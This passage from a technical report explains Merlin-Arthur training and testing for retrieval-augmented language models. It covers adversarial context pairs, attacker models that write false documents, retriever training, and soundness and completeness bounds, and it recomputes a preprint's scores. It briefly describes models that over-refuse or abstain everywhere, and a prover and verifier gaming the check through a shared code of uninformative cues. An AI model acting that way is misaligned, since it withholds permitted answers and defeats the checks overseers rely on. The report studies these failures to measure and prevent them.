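Parcalabescu and her co-authors trained each model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each model trained for 200 steps with 128 questions per step, or 25,600 questions in all. SQuAD 2.0 has more than twice that many unanswerable questions alone, so on that dataset few questions, if any, would have come up twice. Rebuilding pairs during training therefore mostly means building each pair just before the model trains on it.

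The pairs can also be slightly out of date. Each of the 64 GPUs builds contexts for eight questions at a time, for a total of 512, enough for four updates. By the fourth update, the contexts would reflect the model as it was three updates earlier.

### The cost of building pairs during training

Parcalabescu and her co-authors report the time per step on SQuAD. They made no special effort to speed up the masking. The last column shows these times multiplied by 200 steps.

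| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, per step | Added by sentence masks | Added by token masks | Whole run: ordinary / sentence masks / token masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 s | 3 s | 22 s | 20 / 30 / 93 minutes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 s | 6 s | 55 s | 33 / 53 / 217 minutes |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 s | 8 s | 68 s | 43 / 70 / 270 minutes |

Sentence masks make a step 50 to 62 percent longer, while token masks make it about five to six times as long. These increases include only the time spent building the masks. Training on three contexts instead of one should also take longer, but the paper doesn't time this separately.

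Doubling the length of a context would make AtMan's ranking take about four times as long, because there are twice as many sentences to hide and each pass takes about twice as long. Ordinary training would take only about twice as long. The increase in ranking time may be smaller in practice, because part of the measured time seems to be fixed overhead, given that token masks took only seven to nine times as long as sentence masks even though a sentence usually has more than nine tokens.

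Saving the dataset reduces computing time when several runs reuse the same pairs. It may not help a single run, because ranking the sentences of 25,600 contexts takes the same number of passes before training as during it. For the 1B model, sentence masks take about 10 minutes per run, so ten trial runs with different loss weights would need 100 minutes for masks if each run built its own pairs, and 10 minutes if they shared a dataset. If annotators have already marked the evidence, a saved dataset needs no ranking.

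### Following the model's current weaknesses

The main argument for rebuilding pairs during training is that the model soon has little left to learn from a fixed pair. Once it reliably abstains when it sees only the written-form clause, further training on that context changes very little. But it might still accept a 24-month warranty clause as proof that the notice was in time. Searching for contexts that mislead the current model could find that weakness, whereas a fixed dataset covers it only if the developer thought of it beforehand.

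Merlin's supportive contexts may also improve during training. If the rankings get cleaner, as they did in the Merlin-Arthur paper's examples, fewer of the later contexts should lack part of the evidence.

Morgana's contexts can get worse over the same period, because she no longer scores higher for hiding the deadline once the model abstains without it. A developer could let Merlin use the current model and have Morgana keep hiding the sentences that an earlier version of the model or an annotator identified as decisive.

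### Pairs that nobody has checked

A developer can run all the checks for wrong labels and giveaway cues on a saved dataset before training starts, but pairs built during training reach the model unchecked unless the developer adds a judging model to every step. In a run of 25,600 questions with two new contexts each, that model would have to judge 51,200 contexts.

The developer can save the contexts and audit them afterwards, but correcting the errors is harder than with a fixed dataset. If the developer changes the procedure and trains again, the new run builds different contexts, which need their own audit. Comparing two loss functions is also harder, because each run trains on different data. One partial solution is to set aside 100 questions, build their pairs at several points during training, and have people check whether the share of wrong labels is rising.

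Searching for difficult contexts can also increase the effect of wrong labels. Suppose a developer prepares four contexts for each question, 10 percent of the contexts have the wrong label, and each update uses the context with the highest loss. An accurate model will have a low loss on correctly labelled contexts and a high loss on mislabelled ones, so it will train on a wrong label whenever at least one of the four is wrong. If the errors are independent, this happens for 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, of the questions. Choosing contexts at random would keep the share at 10 percent.

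### Choosing the hardest of four contexts

A developer can also build the contexts once and let the model's current behaviour determine which of them to use. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, introduced a method of this kind called RAAT. Each question has four prepared contexts. One contains only a passage with the answer, and the others add one of the following to that passage:

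- a passage retrieved for a different question;
- a distractor on the right subject;
- a passage in which a program has replaced the correct answer with a wrong one.

The target is always the correct answer, so RAAT doesn't teach abstention. At each update, the model computes its loss on all four contexts, and training uses

L_max + 0.1 (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest of the four losses. If the losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.2, the result is 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0² = 1.3. The squared term discourages the model from doing much better on one kind of context than on another. A separate classification loss trains the model to identify which of the four kinds of context it has received.

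Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions and tested it on 3,000 others. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Training | Passage with the answer only | Plus unrelated passage | Plus distractor | Plus false passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
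| Passage with the answer only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
| RetRobust | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 70.9 |
| All four contexts, no selection | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.2 |

Training on all four fixed contexts raised the average by 10.1 points over training on the answer passage alone, although it gave the model four times as many examples. RAAT added another 2.5 points. It mostly selected contexts with distractors or false passages, the same ones that lowered accuracy most in untrained models.

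Part of the 2.5 points came from the two additional loss terms. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points when Fang and colleagues removed the classification loss and by 0.7 when they removed the squared term. If these effects are additive, the remaining 1.3 points or so came from choosing the hardest context. This is a rough estimate because they never removed both terms at once.

Removing the squared term reduced accuracy most on contexts with unrelated passages, from 82.7 to 79.9 percent. On contexts with false passages, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 82.8 percent. This is probably because, without the term, the model rarely trained on the easy contexts and got worse at them. A developer who selects difficult misleading contexts should therefore keep some easy ones in every batch, along with ordinary supportive contexts. Merlin-Arthur training keeps the supportive contexts by giving three-quarters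 of the weight to the original contexts and Merlin's.

### Training an attacker

The adversary can also be a language model that improves during training. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained two models in alternating rounds. The attacker, based on Mistral 7B, writes false documents about a question, and the generator, based on Llama-2-7B, must still answer correctly.

The attacker first writes several documents for each question. Each document's score is the generator's perplexity on the correct answer given only that document, so a higher score means the generator gives the correct answer a lower probability. The attacker then learns to prefer the highest-scoring document to the lowest-scoring one.

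The generator trains on a shuffled list of the retrieved documents and the false ones. One term of its loss penalizes wrong answers, and the other penalizes answer probabilities that differ from those on the original list. The second term has a weight α of 0.2 in the main experiments. The test lists contained five retrieved documents and five false ones written by a different model, Mixtral-8x7B. The table gives the percentage of exact matches after each round.

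| Test questions | Before the rounds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| WebQuestions | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| PopQA (not used in training) | 34.1 | 42.1 | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and on PopQA the second round undid more than half of the gain from the first. α had a large effect. At α = 0.5, accuracy on Natural Questions fell in every round, to 45.5, 44.4 and 41.7 percent. At α = 0, it reached only 48.1 percent after three rounds, even though the attacker was still adapting. An adaptive attacker therefore contributed little without the term that compares the two lists.

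Shuffling also helped, although it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The F1 score on Natural Questions after the first round was 2.2 points lower without shuffling and 4.5 points lower without the false documents.

Zhu and colleagues list the long training time as a limitation. They used 16 A100 GPUs and updated all the weights of both models.

The attacker's examples also pose a problem for teaching abstention, because they contradict the correct answer rather than omit the evidence for it. When the question was about Natalie Portman's character in *Star Wars*, Padmé Amidala, the attacker at first clumsily denied the correct answer. In later rounds it invented plausible names, including "Padmé Amidicla". The attacker earns a higher reward for such inventions because a confident false answer can make the correct one very improbable. To use an attacker for context pairs, a developer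 could reward it for lowering the probability of abstention and discard any document that a judge finds to contain an answer.

### Adversarial training in 2026

Two newer methods extend these ideas to multi-step retrieval and to the retriever. In *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on predetermined noisy contexts adapts poorly to long, complicated contexts. In their method, CARE, a reward model scores the accuracy of responses. One phase alters the contexts to lower the score, and the next uses reinforcement learning on the altered contexts to raise it.

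CARE makes the alterations with text gradients, which typically use a language model's written criticism to decide how to revise a text. Training moves from easy to hard contexts to keep the optimisation smooth. Starting with easy contexts might also help with abstention, because a model that fails on every context at first may learn to abstain on all of them, as the search agents with a fixed reward did.

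*Compete to Complete* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARL, in which the retriever acts as the adversary. It learns to fetch both useful documents and useless ones that challenge the generator, while the generator learns to pick out the useful evidence and answer accurately. Because the retriever selects documents instead of writing them, CARL should avoid the style that marks text as generated. But a document counted as useless may still contain unmarked evidence, so a developer would have to check for it before making abstention the training target.

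Ren and colleagues report better results than other methods under several kinds of noise, and Liu and colleagues report consistent improvements on seven benchmarks. These results support each method as a whole but don't show which part of it caused the improvement. If CARE beats fine-tuning on fixed contexts, for instance, the cause could be the adaptive contexts or the switch to reinforcement learning.

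### Isolating the benefit of rebuilding

The published results for Merlin-Arthur training don't show how much rebuilding contributes either. Parcalabescu and her co-authors compared their trained generators with the untrained models and with ordinary fine-tuning, but not with models trained on a fixed set of Merlin's and Morgana's contexts. The improvement could therefore come from training on both kinds of context, whether or not they are rebuilt as the model changes.

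RAAT comes closer to a test, since one of its baselines was trained on the same four contexts without selecting among them. But RAAT never rebuilds a context, and its advantage over that baseline includes the effect of two extra loss terms. ATM changes the attacker in every round, but Zhu and colleagues report no run with a fixed attacker and the same number of generator rounds.

A direct test would train three copies of a model on the same questions, with the same targets and number of updates. One copy would use fixed pairs built with the untrained model, another would use fixed pairs built with a model that has finished Merlin-Arthur training, and the last would use pairs rebuilt during training. If the copy with rebuilt pairs did best, the reason would probably be that its pairs followed the model's current weaknesses. If it did only as well as the copy with pairs from the finished model,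 the benefit would more likely come from better rankings of the evidence, and a developer could get it from a dataset that people have checked.

Until someone runs such a test, fixed pairs seem the better starting point when a developer can mark or verify the evidence. Building pairs during training makes more sense for a large archive without annotations. As a compromise, a developer can rebuild the pairs in rounds by training on a checked dataset, using the resulting model to build a new dataset, and checking that dataset before continuing.

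### Training the retriever on finished pairs

A misleading context can also teach the retriever what to rank lower. In the supplier case, a retriever might score a contract without its deadline clause almost as high as the complete one, because both concern defects and notices. Parcalabescu and her co-authors therefore used Merlin's contexts as additional positive examples and Morgana's as hard negatives. A generator that had already finished training built these contexts, so the pairs were in effect fixed for the retriever.

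The retriever's score f for a document is the cosine similarity of the question's vector and the document's, divided by a constant called the temperature. The loss is

−log(sum of exp(f) over the positive documents / sum of exp(f) over all documents).

Suppose exp(f) is 8 for the complete contract, 6 for Morgana's version, and 2 for all other documents combined. The loss is −log(8/16), and Morgana's version makes up three-quarters of the negatives' total. Training will therefore push its score down much harder than the scores of the unrelated documents.

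For SQuAD and HotpotQA, the ordinary training set for each question had 14 documents. One was the correct document, and three were copies of it in which a program had removed or replaced the sentence containing the answer. Five others were hard negatives from the dataset, and five were random. Merlin-Arthur training replaced up to four of the 13 negatives, two with Merlin's contexts and two with Morgana's.

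#### Deciding which contexts to use

Merlin's contexts become positives if the generator answers correctly from them. According to the main text, Morgana's become negatives if the generator answers incorrectly (an "unsound" reply in the paper's terms) or abstains.

The printed pseudocode instead requires the reply to be unsound *and* an abstention. No reply can meet that condition, because every abstention is sound.

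| Generator's reply to Morgana's context | Sound? | Used as a negative, according to the main text | Used as a negative, according to the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | No | No |
| Abstention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong answer | No | Yes | No |

A developer who copied the pseudocode would train the retriever without any of Morgana's contexts. The version with "or" is almost certainly intended, since the caption of an experiment in the appendix repeats it. It also has a clear purpose, to exclude contexts where a correct answer suggests that the evidence is still there.

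The generator's errors carry over to the filter. If the generator has memorized the answer, one of Merlin's contexts can become a positive example even though it lacks the evidence. If the generator refuses too often, one of Morgana's contexts can become a negative example even though it still contains the evidence.

#### The gain and the weakened retriever

Training with these contexts raised Recall@1, the share of questions for which the correct document ranks first, by 2 to 11 percentage points over ordinary retriever training. On SQuAD, using both Merlin's and Morgana's contexts worked better than using only Morgana's.

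The retriever in these experiments was a small Granite embedding model from IBM. The released version already performed close to the maximum on these benchmarks, so Parcalabescu and her co-authors deliberately weakened it before training by replacing the last two of its 12 layers with random weights. The gain therefore shows that the contexts helped a damaged retriever relearn its task, but they may not improve the released model, or one that struggles because an archive is difficult.

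The test also resembled the training. For SQuAD and HotpotQA, 21 of the 36 wrong documents for each question were edited copies of the correct one. The final score averaged three test sets, and in two of them the wrong documents had randomly masked words or sentences. Only the retriever trained on Merlin's and Morgana's contexts had masked documents in its training data. A more informative test would use an intact retriever and a company's own archive, and measure how often the passage with the deadline clause appears in the top results.

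## Measuring whether answers depend on the evidence

Two systems with the same accuracy can depend on their documents to very different degrees. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the context. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the context adds 0.50 to the first system's score and 0.10 to the second's.

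To find out whether a model's answers depend on the evidence, a tester has to change the evidence and compare the answers. Other common measures don't test this. Retrieval recall counts how often the search finds the evidence, before the model has read anything. Citation overlap compares the cited passages with those marked as evidence, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

### Rates from a set of context pairs

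Context pairs already contain such a change. Suppose a model gives these replies to 100 pairs:

| Reply | 100 supportive contexts | 100 misleading contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90 | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 10 |
| Abstention | 6 | 78 |

Completeness is the share of supportive contexts on which the model answers correctly, here 90 percent. The over-refusal rate is the share on which it abstains, here 6 percent. On the rest, the model misreads the context and answers incorrectly.

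Soundness measures replies to the misleading contexts and has two definitions. Lenient soundness is the share of replies that are not wrong answers, 12 + 78 = 90 percent. Strict soundness is the share that are abstentions, 78 percent. The unsupported-answer rate is the remaining 22 percent, because the text supported the 12 correct answers no more than the 10 wrong ones.

Parcalabescu and her co-authors use the lenient definition in their preprint, but she uses the strict one in her later post. A gap between the two figures may mean that the model is answering from memory or that some contexts still contain the evidence, so a tester should have a person or a judging model check the contexts for the evidence before attributing the gap to memory.

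The preprint defines groundedness as the share of contexts that still contain the answer or the marked evidence, which should be high for Merlin's contexts and low for Morgana's. Elsewhere, the word usually describes a reply whose claims are supported by the sources. A high groundedness score for Merlin's contexts shows that Merlin kept the evidence, but not that Arthur used it.

### The same questions under four conditions

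Xia's protocol, from June 2026, tests one model on the same questions four times. The scores in the table are invented.

| Condition | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Only the question | 40 |
| Full context | A long input that includes the evidence | 80 |
| Retrieved evidence | The passages that a search returned | 65 |
| Oracle evidence | Only the deciding evidence | 90 |

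The run without evidence gives the model's closed-book answers, and the run with only the deciding evidence shows how much that evidence can add. For either of the other two conditions, Xia calculates what share of the possible gain the model achieved:

(score in the condition − score without evidence) / (score with oracle evidence − score without evidence).

The full context provides (80 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.8 of the gain, and the retrieved passages provide 0.5. The prompt, generation settings and scoring rule have to stay the same throughout, or they could cause the differences.

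The ratio is meaningless if the oracle evidence doesn't raise the score. This can happen when the model can already answer the questions without it or when the annotators marked too little text. Xia calculates the ratio for groups of questions and leaves out the groups where the score doesn't rise, so the average doesn't describe the whole dataset and should appear alongside the plain scores.

The ratio can also exceed 1, because the full context may include a useful sentence that the annotators missed, such as one naming the parties to a contract. A ratio below 0 means the context made the answers worse. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 hides both cases, so Xia also reports the unrestricted values.

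Xia ran the protocol on five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, the models did better with the full context than with the retrieved passages. Better retrieval narrowed some gaps but didn't reverse the result. In synthetic tests, the models made less use of the same evidence when it was embedded in a long input than when it appeared alone.

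None of the four conditions deliberately removes the deciding evidence while keeping the distractors, so a model could get a ratio of 1 and still answer every question whose evidence is missing. Developers who want to measure abstention need to add a misleading context as a fifth condition.

If the prompt allows abstention, a model may decline to answer without evidence even when it remembers the answer. The score without evidence would then be too low, and the ratio would overstate how much the model relies on the documents. It would be safer to require an answer in all four runs and test abstention separately.

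### A code between Merlin and Arthur

Even a perfect score on Merlin's contexts doesn't prove that they contain evidence. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) shows why with pictures of boats and islands, all of which include both sea and sky. Merlin could send Arthur a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would name the right class each time by using the patches as a code, although neither patch distinguishes a boat from an island.

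In a set of supplier contracts, Merlin could show Arthur the written-form clause whenever the notice was late and the governing-law clause whenever it was on time. Arthur could then answer based on which clause he was shown, and completeness would be 100 percent even though he never saw a deadline.

Morgana can exploit this code. When the notice is late, she shows the governing-law clause, and Arthur wrongly replies that it is in time. If Arthur abstains on both clauses to avoid this error, he also abstains on Merlin's contexts, so Merlin must show the deadline instead. High completeness and high soundness together are therefore much better evidence than either alone. Wäldchen and colleagues use both to derive a lower bound on the information in Merlin's selections.

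### Deriving the floor

Suppose the correct answer to "Was the notice in time?" is "yes" for half the contracts in a test set and "no" for the other half, and only the file states how many days had passed, so the question alone gives no information about the answer. Before anyone reads the file, there is one bit of uncertainty about the answer, as with a coin toss. The bound shows how much of that bit Merlin's selected sentences must supply.

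Let e_c be 1 minus completeness and e_s be 1 minus lenient soundness. In the theorem, each is the error rate for whichever of the two answers has more errors. With completeness and soundness both at 90 percent, the argument for 100 "no" cases and 100 "yes" cases goes as follows:

1. Collect all the selections with which Merlin correctly convinces Arthur of a "no". At least 90 of the "no" cases contain one of them.
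2. Any "yes" case that contains one of these selections gives Morgana an opening, because she can send it and Arthur will wrongly reply "no". She succeeds in at most 10 of the "yes" cases, so at most 10 contain such a selection.
3. A selection from this collection therefore comes from a "yes" case at most 10 times in 100. In general, the share is e_s/(1 − e_c + e_s).
4. In up to 10 percent of cases, Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right answer. The proof assumes the worst about those selections and adds all of e_c.

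The same argument applies with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The result is an effective error of

e = e_c + e_s/(1 − e_c + e_s) = 0.1 + 0.1/1.0 = 0.20.

If we took one of Merlin's selections and found another case containing the same sentences, the two cases would have the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on average. Wäldchen and colleagues call this rate of agreement the average precision.

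The last step converts the error into bits with the binary entropy,

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(0.20) is 0.72, so at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain after reading Merlin's selection, and the selection must have provided at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information. This minimum holds even if some selections are more reliable than others. The entropy curve bends downwards, so unequal error rates leave less uncertainty on average than equal ones.

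The floor falls quickly as errors increase. Parcalabescu points out in her post that even an effective error of 5 percent lowers it by 0.29 bits. Small samples therefore leave the floor uncertain. If a tester measured both rates on 200 contexts each, the 95 percent intervals would run from about 85 to 93 percent, and the floor could be between roughly 0.12 and 0.44 bits.

Code that implements the formula also needs to set the floor to 0 when e is 0.5 or more, because the entropy falls again above 0.5. For example, a model that abstains on 90 percent of Merlin's contexts and never gives a wrong answer on Morgana's has an effective error of 0.9. Without this rule, the formula would give a floor of 0.53 bits for a model that almost never answers.

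#### An average, not a certificate for each answer

The theorem gives only an average over many cases, although Parcalabescu suggests in her post that such a number applies to a single answer after the fact. Wäldchen and colleagues derive a weak guarantee about individual selections from the theorem. If the average precision is at least 0.8, at least half of Merlin's selections have a precision of 0.6 or more. An auditor still has to read the contract to check whether a particular answer follows from it.

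### Dividing by the accuracy

The preprint also expresses the floor as a share of the information in the model's answers, called the explained information fraction. For a two-way question, a model with accuracy C provides about 1 − H(C) bits. At 90 percent accuracy this is 0.53 bits, so the fraction is 0.28/0.53 = 0.52.

Of two models with the same completeness and soundness, the less accurate one gets a higher fraction. At 80 percent accuracy, the denominator falls to 0.28 bits and the fraction rises to 1. At 75 percent, the fraction would be 1.47, but a share can't exceed 1. Parcalabescu acknowledges this problem in her post and uses the conditional version instead.

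The conditional version includes only questions the model answered correctly from the original context. It measures completeness and soundness on those questions and treats the denominator as one bit, so the floor and the fraction are equal. A model that is bad at the task overall can still score high if it responds to the evidence in the cases it gets right.

But this also means that the conditional scores cover a different set of questions for each model. In the preprint, Llama-3.2-1B answered 31 percent of the SQuAD 2.0 questions correctly before training and 72 percent after Merlin-Arthur training, so the set used for the earlier score is probably easier. Comparing the two versions only on questions that both answered correctly would remove this difference. The selection may also favour questions that the model has memorised, since it is likely to get those right.

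### Assumptions behind the figure

The calculation so far leaves out three quantities. The full theorem says that the average precision is at least

1 − e_c − (κ/α)e_s / (1 − e_c + (κ/α)e_s/B).

B is the ratio of the more common answer to the less common one. κ measures how unevenly Merlin's selections are spread between the two groups of cases, and α is Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's. Parcalabescu and her co-authors set all three to 1.

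B is the easiest to control, because a tester can choose equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases. An equal split is also needed for the answer to start with one bit of uncertainty. If 90 percent of the answers were "no", the uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits before anyone read the file, and completeness and soundness of 90 percent would then certify nothing.

#### Evenly spread features

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with a set of 14 images in two classes. One class has six images with a single fish each and one image with six fruits. The other has six images with a single fruit each and one image with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help tell the classes apart.

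Merlin can still use fish for one class and fruit for the other. This works in 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can exploit it only in the two crowded ones, so completeness and soundness are both 86 percent. With κ set to 1, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.14 bits, but the true amount of information is 0. With the correct value of κ, which is 6, the formula no longer gives a positive lower bound.

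Something similar could happen in an archive where a long framework agreement combines clauses that other contracts contain separately. Parcalabescu et al. argue that heavily uneven data are negligible when a model extracts answers from a given context, and that filtering could remove the exceptions.

Nobody has measured κ for such data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of possible selections in one document, but this limit helps only with short texts, because a forty-sentence contract allows billions of selections. They also say they can't currently confirm that κ is small for a dataset, although they suspect Merlin would struggle to find the selections that cause trouble.

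Their test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, is encouraging. A small group of pixels often appears in several images, so they could estimate the precision directly from those images. The bound was always below the estimate, as a lower bound should be. The same check is difficult with contracts, because a useful selection of sentences will rarely appear in more than one contract.

#### What the question gives away

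In the image experiments, Arthur receives only the selected pixels. A retrieval-augmented model also receives the question, and it may have memorised the answer. A model that has memorised every answer in a benchmark and ignores the context scores 100 percent on both completeness and lenient soundness, so the formula gives a certified value of a full bit even though the documents contributed nothing.

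Strict soundness corrects this. The same model never abstains on Morgana's contexts, so e_s is 1, the effective error is 0.5 and the floor is 0. In the example with 100 pairs, replacing the lenient 90 percent with the strict 78 percent lowers the floor from 0.28 to 0.12 bits. The preprint's figures use lenient soundness, so some of the information attributed to the context may come from the model's memory.

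#### More than two possible answers

Most questions don't have a yes-or-no answer, so Parcalabescu and her co-authors reduce the outcomes to two, the reference answer and everything else. In the theorem, however, each case belongs to one of two classes, and Arthur has to find out which. If the right outcome is always "the reference answer", Arthur already knows it, so there is no initial bit of uncertainty for the evidence to reduce.

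One way to restore the bit would be to show Arthur a proposed answer to each question and have him judge it from the context, with the proposed answers correct half of the time. The preprint describes its task as binary verification, but it prompts the model to answer the question. It is therefore safer to treat its results for open-ended questions as a score combining two error rates than as a proven amount of information.

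### A weak adversary

The theorem's α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's. It covers only cases that contain a selection Merlin has used to convince Arthur of an answer that is wrong for those cases. The derivation's second step assumed that Morgana always finds such a selection. If she finds it only half the time, 10 successes could mean that 20 cases contain one. The theorem corrects for this by dividing e_s by α.

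κ and α enter the formula only as κ/α, so the table covers both. It keeps completeness and measured soundness at 90 percent.

| κ/α | For example | Effective error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even spread, equally strong Morgana | 0.20 | 0.28 bits |
| 2 | Morgana half as successful as Merlin | 0.28 | 0.14 bits |
| 4 | Morgana a quarter as successful | 0.41 | 0.02 bits |

If the tester keeps α at 1, a weak Morgana can make the number too high, contrary to the claim in Parcalabescu's post that it makes the number "only pessimistic." If Morgana hid sentences at random and never misled Arthur, soundness would be 100 percent. At 90 percent completeness, the formula would then certify 0.53 bits, even if every well-chosen distractor would mislead Arthur.

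Her claim holds on one reading. Her post defines soundness strictly, so if Morgana fails to remove the ten-day clause and Arthur correctly answers "no", the reply counts as a failure. If Arthur reads perfectly but Morgana fails to remove the evidence from 10 percent of her contexts, strict soundness is 90 percent and the floor is 0.56 bits. The floor would be 1 bit if Morgana always removed the evidence.

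This covers only the evidence that she fails to remove, but she can also fail to leave the right distractor. If she removes both the ten-day clause and the written-form clause, Arthur may abstain because nothing left in the file looks like an answer. The test would count this as a success, even though the written-form clause alone would have misled him. The score would be too high under either definition of soundness.

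A weak Merlin reliably makes the bound pessimistic. In one of the MNIST experiments, Merlin was a network that had learned to select pixels using the training images, while Morgana could search each test image directly. The bound was well below the measured precision.

Parcalabescu and her co-authors justify setting α to 1 by giving Merlin and Morgana the same search method. But Morgana may only be able to guess once Arthur is hard to mislead, so the assumption is most doubtful for trained models, whose scores matter most.

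A tester can reduce the risk by using several adversaries. One could search short contexts exhaustively, another could reuse distractors that misled an earlier version of the model, and a third could be a person who chooses distractors by hand. Counting a question as a failure if any adversary gets the model to give an unsupported answer would produce a more cautious soundness figure, but it wouldn't rule out a stronger adversary.

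### The figures in the preprint

The scores in the January 2026 version of the preprint don't follow from the completeness and soundness listed beside them. All of these values are conditional, so applying the formula for the effective error should reproduce the scores up to rounding.

| Model and dataset | Training | Completeness | Soundness | Score in the preprint | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
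| Llama-3.2-1B, SQuAD 2.0 | None | 98% | 89% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 99% | 91% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 98% | 92% | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 100% | 85% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 90% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.28 |

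For the untrained Llama model on SQuAD 2.0, the effective error is 0.02 + 0.11/1.09 = 0.12, which gives a lower bound of 0.47 bits instead of 0. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even the least favourable values that round to 98 and 89 percent give 0.44. On TriviaQA, the same pair of percentages appears with scores of 0.03 and 0.29. For Qwen on that dataset, recomputing reverses the order and puts ordinary fine-tuning ahead of Merlin-Arthur training.

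Part of the discrepancy may arise because the theorem uses the error on the worse of the two classes, while the percentages in the table may be averages over all questions. Errors in a small, difficult class could then bring the score down to 0 without changing the average much. The results fit this explanation. The large gaps occur on SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA, which have unanswerable questions, while all nine scores for HotpotQA, which has none, are within about 0.07 of the recomputed values.

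But using the worse class can only lower a score, and the preprint's 0.55 for Qwen is higher than the recomputed 0.44. The untrained models' values also come from a single batch of questions, which makes them imprecise, but the imprecision shouldn't matter if the percentages and the scores come from the same batch. Parcalabescu and her co-authors discuss neither possibility.

Parcalabescu's post describes runs for the paper with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two more datasets. None of these are in the January version, so a corrected table may exist. Until someone explains the difference, completeness and soundness are a better basis for comparing models than the scores derived from them.

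Even those percentages depend on an unusual scoring method. After the model produced its first token, Parcalabescu and her co-authors supplied the correct beginning of the answer before each further prediction, a procedure called teacher forcing. In the earlier question about *General Hospital*, a model that would have named a different actor could still predict "Burton" once it was given "Steve".

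Teacher forcing makes little difference if a reply counts as correct only when every token is the model's most probable choice, because the wrong first name already fails the test. If each token earns partial credit, teacher forcing makes the model look better than it is. The preprint reports exact matches, which suggests it uses the stricter rule. Teacher forcing also can't show what else the model would have written, such as an unsupported claim after a correct answer. Testers who want to know how a model will behave with users should let it write the whole reply and score that.

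## What trained models do, and how failures show

Parcalabescu and her co-authors compared each Merlin-Arthur model with two baselines: the released model and the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on only the original contexts. Both kinds of training lasted 200 steps. Every version received the same instruction to reply "Reject" if the context didn't contain the answer, so the instruction can't account for the differences between them.

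### Three models on three datasets

Each table cell gives three percentages, in order, for the released model, the model after ordinary fine-tuning, and the model after Merlin-Arthur training. Accuracy is measured on the original contexts. Completeness and soundness are the conditional versions, and soundness is the lenient kind.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
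| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 51 / 80 / 83 | 93 / 98 / 90 | 35 / 26 / 90 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 94 | 51 / 28 / 92 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 44 / 84 / 86 | 94 / 99 / 93 | 39 / 24 / 92 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama-3.2-1B | 31 / 74 / 72 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 96 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama-3.2-3B | 48 / 79 / 80 | 98 / 99 / 97 | 83 / 78 / 97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Qwen3-4B | 46 / 81 / 80 | 97 / 99 / 95 | 92 / 84 / 98 |
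| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 27 / 59 / 57 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 95 / 91 / 91 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 43 / 60 / 63 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 62 / 95 / 93 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-4B | 37 / 62 / 62 | 98 / 98 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 85 |

The largest gains are on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset therefore includes no examples where the model should abstain, and it lowered soundness in all three models. As released, Llama-3.2-1B gave wrong answers on 65 percent of Morgana's contexts. The figure was 74 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 10 percent after Merlin-Arthur training. Accuracy on the original contexts was 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 83 percent after Merlin-Arthur training, so the gain in soundness did not come from refusing to answer on those contexts.

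Despite this gain, completeness on Merlin's contexts for HotpotQA was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the lost answers may have been ones the model should not have given, because Merlin's contexts for the ordinarily fine-tuned model contained the marked evidence less often. Parcalabescu and her co-authors say that Merlin could get that model to answer by using incidental cues.

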